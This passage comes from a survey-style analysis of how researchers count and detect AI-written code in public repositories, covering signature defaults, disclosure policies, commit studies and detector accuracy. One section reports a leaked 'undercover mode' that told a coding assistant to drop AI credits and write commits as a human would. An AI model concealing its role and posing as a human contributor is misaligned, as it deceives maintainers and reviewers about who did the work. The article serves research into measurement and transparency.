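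The default also affects which developers declare AI use. Where a tool signs automatically, a missing signature often means that someone deliberately left it out, perhaps because of an employer's rules or a dislike of advertising in commit messages. Most users probably keep the default, so the signed commits should be fairly typical of that tool. If a tool signs only on request, the signed commits come from the minority who chose to disclose. Signed Claude Code commits are therefore a better guide to Claude Code's work than signed commits from VS Code are to Copilot's, at least before April 2026.

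Unequal defaults can mislead a study even when declaration is random among each tool's users. The earlier invented project had 400 AI commits with a defect rate of 12% and 600 human commits with a rate of 8%. Suppose two tools wrote 200 of the AI commits each. Tool A signs 80% of its commits and has a defect rate of 8%, while tool B signs 10% and has a rate of 16%. The 180 signed commits are mostly tool A's, so their defect rate is 8.9%. The commits labelled human include most of tool B's work and have a rate of 9.8%. The study would find a slightly lower defect rate for AI code than for human code, when the true rate is 4 points higher.

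If the defect rates were swapped, so that the tool that signs more had the higher rate, the same study would report a gap of 6.7 points. Reporting each tool separately would give the right defect rate for each, but would leave their unsigned commits in the human group.

### How VS Code came to credit Copilot for other people's work

Microsoft introduced a setting for crediting Copilot in Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), the release notes of March 4. It had three values:

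- "off", the default, added nothing.
- "chatAndAgent" added a co-author trailer when Copilot's chat or agent mode had generated code.
- "all" added the trailer for any AI-generated code, including inline completions.

VS Code added the trailer only to commits made inside the editor. If a developer generated code in the editor but committed it from the command line, the commit would have no trailer, whatever the setting.

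*This could cost people their jobs* (Windows Central) reports that an April 16 change to Visual Studio Code's Git extension switched the default for naming Copilot as a co-author from "off" to "all". Microsoft described a narrower default in its notes for version 1.118 (2026), released on April 29. Under that default, the editor would name Copilot when Copilot had changed files during chat or agent work. The German technology site heise tried that version on a Mac and found the default set to "chatAndAgent", which matches Microsoft's description (*WTF*).

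heise reports that several users complained under the change that the editor was crediting Copilot with work it had not done. One developer wrote that they had disabled the editor's AI features and still got the trailer, in a comment that someone copied to a FreeBSD forum thread, *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*.

Microsoft restored the old default in Visual Studio Code 1.119, released on May 6, but the release notes for that version (Visual Studio Code, 2026) don't mention the reversal. The default had gone from "off" to "all" to "chatAndAgent" and back to "off" in about three weeks.

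The false credits can remain in a project's history after the bug is fixed. At 3GPP, which develops standards for mobile networks, someone opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to remove a Copilot credit from a commit. Changing a commit's message means replacing the commit, which is awkward once other people have copied it, so many projects have probably left such credits in place. A researcher who counts Copilot trailers over time could find a rise in late April 2026 and a fall in May even if nobody had changed how they used Copilot.

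False AI credits distort results most when true ones are rare. In the earlier example with typical declared commits, 100 of the 400 AI commits carried a signature, and the study found a gap of 2.7 points instead of the true 4. If an editor also credits AI on 100 randomly chosen human commits, half of the AI-labelled group is human work, and the measured gap drops to 0.5 points. The bug may have been much rarer than that. It is unclear how many commits it affected, and a trailer from those weeks looks the same whether or not Copilot helped.

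### Project rules and reasons to keep quiet

Some projects tell contributors whether to disclose AI use. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for such rules in 1,000 of the most-starred active GitHub repositories. They searched contribution guidelines for AI terms, read the matches, and added files with names such as "AI_POLICY". They found policies in 118 repositories, of which 60 welcome AI help and 32 permit it without encouraging it, so 78% allow it. The other 26 discourage or forbid it.

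Hora and Robbes report that 60 of the policies require disclosure, which is 51% of the policies and 6% of the 1,000 projects. The count is slightly too high because it includes Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, whose policy only encourages disclosure. Other policies ask for disclosure when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the code, and leave contributors to decide what that means. The database project ClickHouse explicitly does not require disclosure because it considers AI a normal tool, like a keyboard.

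A contributor can disclose AI use as a project requires and still be missed by a study. Several projects, including Microsoft's TypeScript, ask for disclosure in the pull request's description, which Git's history doesn't contain. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, asks for it in the title. Electron asks for an "Assisted-By" trailer, which a search for "Co-authored-by" would miss. Hora and Robbes studied the rules but not whether contributors follow them, which they list as an open question.

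Developers have reasons to disclose AI use. Disclosure can help reviewers decide what to check, and some projects penalize contributors who don't disclose. OWASP warns that it may close or delete contributions to its collection of security guides if they involve undeclared AI use. The Deno project, which develops a JavaScript runtime, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI tools as long as they disclose them.

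Developers also have reasons to conceal AI use. Kraishan argues that they fear a negative reaction from their peers, but the study inferred motives from commit messages and did not ask developers. People who use AI without their employer's approval would also have a reason to hide it. Windows Central took its headline from a user's worry that a false Copilot credit could make it look as if someone had done this.

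A ban creates the clearest incentive to hide AI use. The developers of the drawing program Aseprite say they won't merge code that AI generated or co-authored, so contributors who used AI have a chance of getting their changes accepted only if they don't disclose it. But a ban may also persuade many people not to use AI on that project, which would leave less AI work to hide. Counting policies can't show which effect is larger. Researchers would need to compare undeclared AI use before and after a ban, or survey contributors anonymously.

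Projects that ban AI would have almost no AI signatures whether contributors obeyed the ban or ignored it, so their code can't be assumed to be human-written.

### Claude Code's "undercover mode"

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a routine update had included an internal debugging file. The leak exposed the software around the language model, which Fortune (2026) calls the "harness". It tells the model how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour.

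Developers found an "undercover mode" in Claude Code's source code. It applied to Anthropic employees who used Claude Code on public and open-source repositories, according to AkitaOnRails (2026), and it added instructions to the system prompt, the text the model receives before a user's request. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that the instructions told Claude Code to leave out co-author lines and any mention of Claude or Anthropic, and to write commit messages "as a human developer would".

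People disagreed about what the mode was for. According to Kilo's summary, some Hacker News commenters thought it mainly kept the names of internal projects and unreleased models out of public view. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that it may have let Anthropic test advanced models and work with partners. Critics saw an AI system posing as a human contributor. The independent developer Alex Kim accepted hiding internal names but objected to hiding the AI's involvement, in an analysis quoted in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*: "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." Kim also noted that users could force the mode on but not off. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

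The two readings are compatible. Secrecy about unreleased models explains why Anthropic would remove codenames, since a trailer naming such a model would reveal it. Secrecy explains less well why the mode also removed the name of Claude Code, a publicly sold product. With a neutral line such as "written with an AI tool", maintainers would have known that AI was involved without seeing the codenames.

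Whatever the mode's purpose, a study that searches commits for signatures would count any AI work done in this mode as human. The leaked code shows how the mode worked but not how many commits it affected. Anthropic's staff are a tiny share of Claude Code's users, though their work may be unusual because they can use models that the public cannot. The leak also weakens Kraishan's suggestion that Claude's high rate of disclosure reflects the company's commitment to transparency.

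### The direction of the bias

These patterns bias counts of AI work more predictably than they bias comparisons of quality.

| Pattern | Measured amount of AI work | Measured defect rate of AI code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| A tool adds no signature by default | Too low | Either direction, depending on how that tool's code compares with other AI code |
| An editor credits AI for human work | Too high | Gap moves towards zero if the false credits fall at random |
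| Developers mention AI when they fix its bugs | Too low | AI looks worse than it is |
| Projects require both disclosure and careful review | Too low, because other projects stay silent | AI looks better than it is |
| Contributors hide AI use from projects that ban it | Too low | Unknown |
| A company hides its own staff's AI use | Too low | Unknown, and probably a small effect |

AI code plausibly looks better in projects with disclosure rules, but the evidence is indirect because Hora and Robbes did not measure the code's quality. They found that 74% of the AI policies require a person to stay involved, usually by reviewing and understanding the code before submitting it. If contributors comply, disclosed AI code in these projects has had more human attention than AI code elsewhere.

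When a project bans AI code, hidden AI code that still gets merged may be better than average, because it has passed reviewers who would have rejected anything that looked machine-made. But a contributor who ignores the project's rule on AI may also ignore its rules on testing, which could make the code worse.

Most of the errors hide AI work, so a count of declared commits is usually a minimum for AI use. The main exception is Copilot trailers from VS Code in the spring of 2026, which need to be handled separately. Neither study of what developers write about AI can show which way the errors bias defect estimates, because neither compared declared and undeclared code from the same tool. Kraishan measured comments and tone, and Xiao and colleagues measured churn across whole projects.

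The direction of the bias is clearer in productivity studies. If AI makes people faster, undeclared users in the control group make it look less helpful than it is, regardless of why they didn't declare their use.

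## Counts of AI work in public repositories

In 2026, researchers and industry analysts published figures for AI's presence in public repositories that ranged from under 1% to more than 70%. They searched different projects for different signatures, and some counted commits while others counted pull requests or whole projects.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026) made the broadest count, in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They searched three snapshots of World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other sites. The snapshots date from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers removed forks (copies of a project) so that copied commits would not inflate the totals.

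### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus sort agents by the traces they leave and search for each kind of trace separately. The examples in the table come from the December 2024 snapshot. The last column gives the share of matches that proved correct in a hand check of the two later snapshots.

| Trace | Search method | Example | Correct matches (Oct 2025, Apr 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Look up the agent's email address among commit authors | OpenHands: 7,972 commits | 100%, 100% |
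| Message signature | Search commit messages for set phrases and trailers | Replit: 385,668 commits | 75.0%, 90.5% |
| Altered author name | Search for a suffix such as "(aider)" after a person's name | Aider: 25,215 commits by 355 developers | 78.9%, 86.8% |
| Configuration file only | Look for files that hold an agent's settings or instructions | GitHub Copilot: 92,276 projects | not checked, 92.0% |

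Each search finds agents that the others miss. Only four projects in the first snapshot had a configuration file for Aider, a command-line coding tool, so a search for files would have missed nearly all of its work. Copilot had files in 92,276 projects but traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. A configuration file is weaker evidence than a signed commit because it shows only that someone prepared the project for an agent.

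For the hand check, Khosravani and Mockus drew random samples for each combination of trace, agent and snapshot, and marked each match as right, wrong or uncertain. They report 495 labels, though the groups they list add up to 485. They aimed for 30 labels per sample for the agents whose traces seemed most likely to change and eight for the others. The percentages in the table pool several agents, so they can't be used to correct the count for any single agent.

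The check also exposed faulty searches. The first search phrase for Replit, a service for building apps, matched only four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, and only one was correct. A corrected search found 312,705 commits. For Codex, a search for "codex" matched human commits about unrelated things with that name. Khosravani and Mockus narrowed the search to two exact phrases, which left 843 commits.

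They then tried to separate commits that an agent wrote from human commits with an AI trailer. They judged that an agent had written or formatted the whole commit in 139 of the 146 correct signature matches in their samples, and that a person had written the other seven (4.8%). With a sample of this size, the true share of human commits could be from about 2% to 10%.

That share also depends on how well commit messages indicate who wrote the code. The labellers worked from each commit's message and a link to its project, neither of which would show human edits made before the commit. Khosravani and Mockus recommend treating these commits as "agent-touched", a safer description than "agent-written".

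### Why the bot account finds 3% of Claude Code's commits

In the October 2025 snapshot, a search of the author field found 28,154 commits with Claude's email address. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched for signatures in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the author search had found only 3.3% of the commits they could detect. Claude Code usually commits under the developer's name, so most of its commits mention Claude only in the message. Adding the message search moved Claude Code from fifth to second among the agents in the snapshot, behind Copilot's agent.

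Khosravani and Mockus conclude that estimates based on a single signal are too low by at least a factor of 30. For Claude Code, this is true of estimates based on the bot account but not of those based on message signatures. Of the 28,154 commits from the account, 21,971 also had a signature in the message, so a search of messages alone would have missed only 6,183 of the 850,157 commits, or 0.7%.

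### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commits with the pull requests in AIDev.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex has almost a thousand pull requests for every commit. Apart from the search method, the two columns differ in that one pull request can contain many commits, and the commits run a few months later than the pull requests. Neither of these differences could explain the Codex ratio.

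Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to how Codex and Cursor work. Both can run on their makers' servers and submit pull requests, and a project that squashes those pull requests erases the agent's name. Codex may be hidden even without squashing, though, because AIDev recognises it by branch name, which commits never record.

Cursor's count of zero probably reflects the search method more than Cursor's actual activity. Khosravani and Mockus describe searching for Cursor's commits by looking for the suffix "[cursor]" after the author's name, but they found no evidence that Cursor uses such a suffix. Ghaleb found that most of Cursor's pull requests in AIDev carry the committer name "cursoragent".

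The two methods also find different projects. During the months that AIDev covers, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev included Claude Code pull requests from 1,915. Khosravani and Mockus calculate that a census of pull requests misses 79% of the 7,102, which implies that about 1,500 repositories appear in both sets. The commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 Codex repositories in AIDev. Devin leaves clear traces in both commits and pull requests, and 3,657 of its 4,747 repositories in AIDev also appear in the commit data.

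Codex appears to dominate open-source development, and Claude Code appears to have hardly any users, when agents are ranked by pull requests, but ranking them by commits suggests the opposite.

### Why Devin seems to do different work in each

Many developers begin the title of a commit or pull request with a word for the type of change, such as "feat" for a new feature or "fix" for a bug fix. Among Devin's pull requests with such titles, 45% were features and 27% were fixes. Among its commits, 21% were features and 46% were fixes. The tool and the classification method were the same, so Khosravani and Mockus conclude that the kind of work an agent appears to do depends mainly on how people deploy it and where researchers look.

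The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Suppose Devin opens two pull requests. One adds a feature in its first commit and fixes mistakes in that feature in three more. The other fixes an old bug in a single commit. Features account for half of the pull requests but only one of the five commits, even though Devin's work and the way it was deployed are the same in both counts.

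The two samples also come from different projects and periods. AIDev's pull requests end in mid-2025, while the Devin commits date from December 2025 to April 2026. People may have given Devin different tasks by then. Khosravani and Mockus acknowledge not matching the projects but consider the reversal too large for sampling to explain.

A study that took its AI work from pull requests and its human work from commits would find that agents build features while people fix bugs, even if both did the same mix of work. Comparisons between agents would have the same problem, since most of the Codex data is pull requests and most of the Claude Code data is commits.

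### The unknown remainder

Khosravani and Mockus state that their absolute recall is unknown. The 3.3% figure compares one search with all their searches combined, and nobody knows how many Claude Code commits left no trace that any of the searches could find. They describe their count of 850,157 as a lower bound.

Configuration files suggest that counts of signed commits miss some AI work. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of these also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. In the other 36.4%, developers may have used Claude Code without including its signature in their commits, or set it up and never used it. Khosravani and Mockus decline to call these projects non-users.

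Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from two overlapping lists. If the second list contains a fifth of the names on the first, it probably contains about a fifth of the whole population. This works only if names missing from one list are no more likely than others to be missing from the other list. For Claude Code, the commit search and AIDev both rely heavily on the same co-author line. A developer who switches it off disappears from both, so the calculation would mostly estimate how many projects have signed Claude Code work.

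### Under 1% or over 4% of commits

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, published by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk on July 30, 2026, gives the lowest figure. RedMonk chose fifteen widely used projects, five each with small, medium and large numbers of contributors. It counted a commit as AI work if an autonomous agent was the author or a co-author trailer named an AI tool. Under 1% of the approximately 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026 met this test. Two projects accounted for 73% of the matches, and almost half of the projects had none.

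RedMonk presents the figure as a minimum that can be wrong only by missing AI work. That is nearly right, but the period covered includes the weeks in spring 2026 when VS Code credited Copilot for work it had not done. The figure can't support RedMonk's reassurance that AI "slop" has not overrun open-source projects, because a minimum is compatible with any amount of undeclared AI work.

A wider count for the same six months covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the software packages that other projects depend on most. It searched for four kinds of declaration instead of two, adding "Assisted-by" trailers that name an AI tool and the formats that particular tools use. It found a declaration on 12,720 of 308,354 commits, or 4.13%. Running both searches on both sets of projects shows where the difference comes from:

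| Projects | RedMonk's two kinds of declaration | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| The 5,682 repositories | 3.57% | 4.13% |

The extra searches add about half a percentage point in either sample, while changing the projects sampled adds about three points. RedMonk deliberately favoured projects written in C, an older programming language, and warns readers about this bias. The larger sample includes many smaller and newer projects, and many that companies run.

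Even the larger sample depends heavily on a few owners. Ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of the declarations found over a full year. The rate among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform was 6.84%, the highest of any large group, but it was 0.88% without the repositories of Microsoft and its related organisations.

The monthly rate in these repositories rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The steepest part of the rise came from Claude Code's co-author lines, which appeared in 97 commits in December 2025 and 2,037 in March 2026. Cursor's and Copilot's trailers stayed rare over those months, so the jump came from one tool rather than a general change in how developers disclose AI use. It could reflect more use of Claude Code, or a shift to it from tools that don't add co-author lines.

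Khosravani and Mockus found that the AI share of commits rose over the same winter, from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. Their percentages cover only projects with at least one detected AI commit, so they are not shares of all open-source work.

### Counting projects instead of commits

Surveys of whole projects give much higher figures. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of 63 tools in 128,018 GitHub projects, each with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. As of February 21, 2026, they estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted coding agents. The survey searches files and commits as well as pull requests, although Khosravani and Mockus describe it as one that tracks pull requests.

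The lower figure combines two groups of projects. Robbes and colleagues found 15,467 projects that either contained agent files or named them in Git's ignore list. Of the remaining 112,551 projects, 12,951 had AI-labelled commits or pull requests. Together, the two groups contain 28,418 projects, or 22.20% of the total.

The higher figure adds an estimate of hidden adopters. Among projects with agent files, 61.03% also had AI-labelled commits. Robbes and colleagues assumed that the same percentage of adopters without agent files had such commits. The 12,951 projects would then represent about 21,220 adopters (12,951 ÷ 0.6103), which brings the total to 28.66%.

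They call this a very rough approximation, and it could be too low or too high. Developers who keep agent files out of a project may also remove signatures, in which case the real number is higher. But some projects with agent files may never have used the agent. If so, commits reveal more than 61% of real users, and the correction is too large.

These figures are much higher than the commit counts mainly because a project counts as an adopter after a single trace. In the 5,682-repository count, 2.93% of commits over the year to July 29, 2026 had a declaration, but 687 of the 3,533 repositories active that year, or 19%, had at least one such commit. Both percentages come from the same commits, and the second is close to the lower estimate from Robbes and colleagues.

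The percentage of projects with AI work also depends on which projects are counted. Khosravani and Mockus found AI-labelled commits in 315,426 projects between December 2025 and April 2026. That is well under 1% of their archive's repositories, many of which have probably been inactive for years. Robbes and colleagues included only projects with recent activity.

Repeated surveys show rapid growth. The same group's earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. By early April 2026, the estimate for the projects in *Agentic Much?* was 26.46% to 32.89%.

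*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports an adoption rate of 71.83% to 76.15% for projects created after August 29, 2025. The entry requirements probably raised this figure. A project only a few months old needed 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, which is easier to reach with agents. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have selected for projects built with agents.

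Robbes and colleagues also found a possible sign of undeclared AI work. The median human-labelled commit added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, while the median AI-labelled commit added 30 and 42. They consider such a large increase in human output implausible and suspect that many of the "human" commits are unsigned agent work.

This is plausible but not conclusive. New projects consist mostly of new files, so people may also make larger commits in them. Comparing them with projects that were equally young in 2022, before coding agents, would separate the two explanations.

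### Estimates from vocabulary

All the counts so far depend on explicit traces. Researchers can also look for words that AI systems use much more often than people do. This lets them estimate the AI share of a large collection without determining who wrote any single item.

In an invented example, a phrase appears in 0.1% of human-written pull request descriptions and 5% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 2.3% of all descriptions, the AI share is

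(2.3 − 0.1) ÷ (5 − 0.1) = 45%

A person could still have written a description that contains the phrase, and most AI-written descriptions don't contain it. The estimate works only for the collection as a whole, and only if the two starting rates are right.

The programmer Louis Abraham analyzed a sample of GitHub pull requests in a project called "load-bearing", after a phrase that Claude often uses. According to the project's account of its method, quoted in Gruber (2026), he grouped the pull request descriptions by their words, without telling the program what to look for, and obtained eight groups. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026.

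Abraham used k-means clustering. The program begins with eight provisional word profiles and assigns each description to the profile that best matches its word frequencies. It then recalculates each profile from the descriptions assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Every description must go into one of the eight groups, even if it fits none of them well.

Gruber presents the result as evidence of how repetitive Claude's wording is. Abraham cautions that the analysis tracks a group of words and does not identify Claude's writing, which would require examples of known authorship. Some of the other groups reflect a language or subject, and one contains descriptions in French and Spanish. An AI-written description in French would probably fall into that group, so 45% could be too low. It could also be too high, because people who read AI-written text all day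 may begin to write like it.

Changes in the models can also distort the trend. If a new model uses the group's words more often than its predecessor did, the group will grow even if nobody uses AI more. *The LLMs yearn for the spines* (Wayne, 2026) counted public pull requests with the word "spine" in the title. There were about 20 times as many from January to August 2026 as in all of 2025, while the total number of pull requests grew only about 1.5 times. General growth can't explain that increase, but "spine" appeared in only about 17,000 of 110 million titles. Estimating AI's share of pull requests from that count would require knowing how often each model uses the word.

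The 45% also needs care when compared with the signature counts, because it is not an estimate of how much AI work is undeclared. hrbrmstr (2026) quotes a summary from Abraham's page that describes the sample as "human-attributed" pull requests. This may mean only that they came from people's accounts, in which case they include openly declared work by Codex and Claude Code.

A count of AI-written descriptions is not an estimate of AI-written code either. Some developers write the code and let an AI tool describe it, as may have happened at PancakeSwap. Others do the reverse. *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions*, a post on the blog of the web framework Laravel, urges developers to write the description themselves even when an agent has done most of the implementation. If a team followed this advice, agents could write nearly all of its code and its work would still be counted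 as human-written.

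## Detecting AI-written code when nothing declares it

Researchers can use word counts to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains, but to compare AI and human code, they need a label for every item. A detector scores each snippet, commit or pull request from its content alone, and researchers treat everything above a chosen threshold as AI work.

Two kinds of error matter. A detector can miss AI work, which lowers its recall (the share of true AI work it catches), or flag human work, which lowers its precision. The F1 score combines the two:

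F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Another common measure, AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written item above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Detectors that read only code

GPTSniffer, published in 2024, was one of the first detectors built for code. Its developers fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and ordinary text, on snippets from ChatGPT and from people. DetectCodeGPT followed in 2025. Both detectors classify each snippet in isolation.

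Other detectors need no labelled examples. They make small changes to a text and measure how much the probability a language model assigns to it falls. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) explains that this probability tends to drop for machine-generated text and changes less for human text. AIGCode Detector applies this idea to code.

Researchers usually test detectors on programming exercises. They collect human solutions, ask a model to solve the same exercises, and have the detector classify each solution as human or AI-written. Two benchmarks from 2025 widened the range of models and languages. CodeMirage has 210,000 samples in ten programming languages, and DroidCollection has more than a million samples and covers 43 models. On CodeMirage, the best trained detectors reached F1 scores above 80% even for models that were not in their training data.

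In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) showed how much those results depend on the test code resembling the training code. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithm puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on a million samples that included other languages, research code and general-purpose software. The table gives the average macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the AI and human classes.

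| Test code | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Puzzles, same languages | 0.63 |
| Puzzles, new languages | 0.42 |
| Other software, same languages | 0.20 |
| Other software, new languages | 0.21 |

The detectors' scores fell more when the type of software changed than when the programming language did. Over the whole test, random guessing scored 0.46, higher than any of the trained detectors. Six of the simpler detectors scored 0.18, the same score they would get by calling every sample AI. Orel and colleagues also found human samples that every model called AI, but no AI samples that every model called human. The detectors tended to classify unfamiliar human code as AI-written.

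The one better result came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model with no training for the task, which scored 0.62 on a 5% sample when asked to reason step by step. Newer models may do better, but 0.62 is too low for labeling a dataset.

### Code with more than one author

*AICD Bench* also includes hybrid code, mostly human programs that a model had rewritten or completed. The best detector identified 39% of the hybrid samples as hybrid and labelled 58% as fully AI-written. A defect study that made the same mistake would count bugs already in the human version as the AI's.

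Patterson and colleagues tested whether detectors can find the AI-written lines inside a file. They started with 4,814 Python files from a collection released in 2019, before AI assistants were in use. A language model chose parts of each file, replaced them with comments describing what the code should do, and wrote new code from those comments. This worked with at least one of three models for 4,196 of the files and produced 10,488 new versions, in which 17% of the lines were AI-written.

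AIGCode Detector had the best F1 scores, 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for blocks of consecutive lines by the same author, but it probably performed worse than these scores suggest. An F1 score for one class always lies between its precision and its recall, but the block score of 0.48 is lower than both the reported precision of 0.54 and the reported recall of 0.56. The published figures therefore seem to be averages over the AI and human classes. If so, recall values between 0.49 and 0.57 mean the detector did little better than random guessing.

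The other detector in the test, DroidDetect, labelled almost everything as AI-written. For one of the models, it caught 99% of the AI-written lines with substantial content, but 73% of the lines it flagged were human-written. Its scores appear to cover only the AI class, so they do not support the conclusion that AIGCode Detector easily outperformed it.

Real commits are even harder to classify. *AICD Bench* leaves out snippets shorter than six lines and code that cannot be parsed, but a commit may change three lines in the middle of a function. Those lines also have to fit the surrounding code, so the project's conventions may hide the author's style.

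### Naming the agent behind a pull request

Commits and pull requests offer more evidence than code alone because they include text explaining the change. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used this evidence to identify which of five agents had produced each of 33,580 pull requests in AIDev. The classifier, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It used 41 features, such as description length, number of links and the density of comments in the code, and achieved an F1 of 97.2%.

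That figure doesn't measure how well the method separates AI from human work, because the data contained no human pull requests. It is also an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex accounts for 65% of them. The F1 score was 99% for Codex and Copilot but 67% for Claude Code, and the unweighted average across the five agents is 89%. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of the others to Devin.

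Some of the fingerprint came from explicit signatures. The most informative feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and a trailer naming the agent adds lines to a message. In the later AgenTag study, Ghaleb measured this feature with and without explicit markers. The average share of multi-line messages was 84% with markers and 28% without them for Devin, and 55% and 2% for Copilot.

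AgenTag also found that Codex's messages are unusually short, with a median of 35 characters. This reversed the conclusion of the fingerprinting study, which had described Codex as the agent that writes extensive multi-line messages because that feature best distinguished it. The importance score measured how well message format separated Codex from the other agents, but not whether Codex wrote multi-line messages more or less often than they did.

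### Separating AI from human pull requests

For AgenTag, Ghaleb added the 6,618 pull requests labeled human in AIDev. Before training, he removed trailers, links to AI tools, vendor templates and tool names, so the detector had to rely on other evidence. On a sample that was half AI and half human, the detector reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

| Evidence used | F1 on balanced data |
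|---|---|
| Code changes only | 0.65 |
| Title and description | 0.85 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.88 |
| All text and other features | 0.89 |

The detector could have learned to recognise projects instead of authors, because AIDev's human pull requests come from more popular repositories than its AI ones. Ghaleb repeated the test with repositories of similar popularity, and the F1 fell only to 0.86. In a stricter test, the version that uses only titles and descriptions scored 0.81 on pull requests from repositories it had not seen in training, all drawn from a pool of projects with both AI and human work.

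AgenTag also reports an audit that found explicit AI markers in 334 of these 6,618 pull requests, or 5.0%. This is a minimum for AI involvement, partly because the audit could not find unmarked AI work. If one in four AI-assisted pull requests carried a marker, the true number would be about 1,340, or 20% of the sample. The audit also searched only the text of the pull requests, so it missed trailers that appeared only in commits, and it counted only marks that name an AI tool or come from one. The 5.0% is not a minimum for AI-written code, because in some cases AI may have written only the description.

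The detector's scores suggest that the sample contains more AI work than is declared. Although Ghaleb removed the markers before scoring, 39.1% of the pull requests that scored above 0.9 had originally contained a marker. Ghaleb read the 40 highest-scoring pull requests. Of these, 14 declared AI use, another 16 had the structured descriptions and commit style typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive.

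The detector scored 693 of the human-labelled pull requests, or 10.5%, above 0.5. Ghaleb treats this as an upper bound on the share of wrong labels, but the true share could be higher. The detector was trained on these same labels, so it learned to classify undeclared AI work as human. Any detector also misses some AI work.

### Finding commits after removing their signatures

Horikawa and colleagues set a harder test, with single commits instead of pull requests and with AI work as rare as it is in practice. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories in three periods of 15 months:

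- March 2020 to June 2021, before AI coding assistants
- September 2023 to December 2024, with assistants but before coding agents
- June 2025 to August 2026, with coding agents

They identified agent commits by their signatures, removed the signatures, and tested whether detectors could still find the commits. Each detector had to classify commits from repositories it had not trained on. The main test set had 2,704,768 commits from the third period, 5.9% of them labelled as AI.

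The XGBoost detector used 32 measurements of the message and the change. The other main detector used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest.

| Detector and evidence | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, message and change | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
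| TF-IDF, code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

TF-IDF with the commit message and code change had an AUC of 0.859. Still, at the threshold the researchers had chosen on separate data, it missed half of the AI-labelled commits, and two thirds of the commits it flagged were human-labelled.

Adding the code change to the message did not improve the AUC. A different classifier, based on CodeBERT, did even worse on code changes alone, with an AUC of 0.589 on a sample of 4,000 commits. As AgenTag had found with pull requests, agents differ from people much more in how they describe a change than in the code they write.

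### How much of the signal is length

The clearest difference is that agents write more. In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message has 73 words and a typical human one has 10. A simple detector that used only the message's word count and the numbers of changed lines and files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as XGBoost with all 32 measurements.

Horikawa and colleagues therefore paired each agent commit with a human-labelled one from the same repository, programming language and month, with a similar message length and number of changed lines and files. XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, so it picked the right commit in only about 54 of every 100 pairs. TF-IDF's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600, and was 0.533 when it used only the code change. Copilot's commits remained somewhat easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for TF-IDF.

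Matching by size removes some real evidence, since Claude Code tends to write long messages. But message length is an unreliable signal, because it disappears when a project squashes each pull request and keeps only the title, or when a developer lets the agent write the code and then writes a short message by hand.

Incomplete masking can make a detector look much better than it is. Many Copilot commits contain co-author lines or a line reading "Initial plan". When Horikawa and colleagues left these lines in, TF-IDF's AUC for Copilot on the matched pairs rose from 0.737 to 0.907.

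### New agents and later months

A detector in use will have to classify code from agents that were not in its training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of training, together with every repository where it appeared, and tested the detector on that agent's code.

| Agent left out of training | XGBoost AUC | TF-IDF AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
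| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
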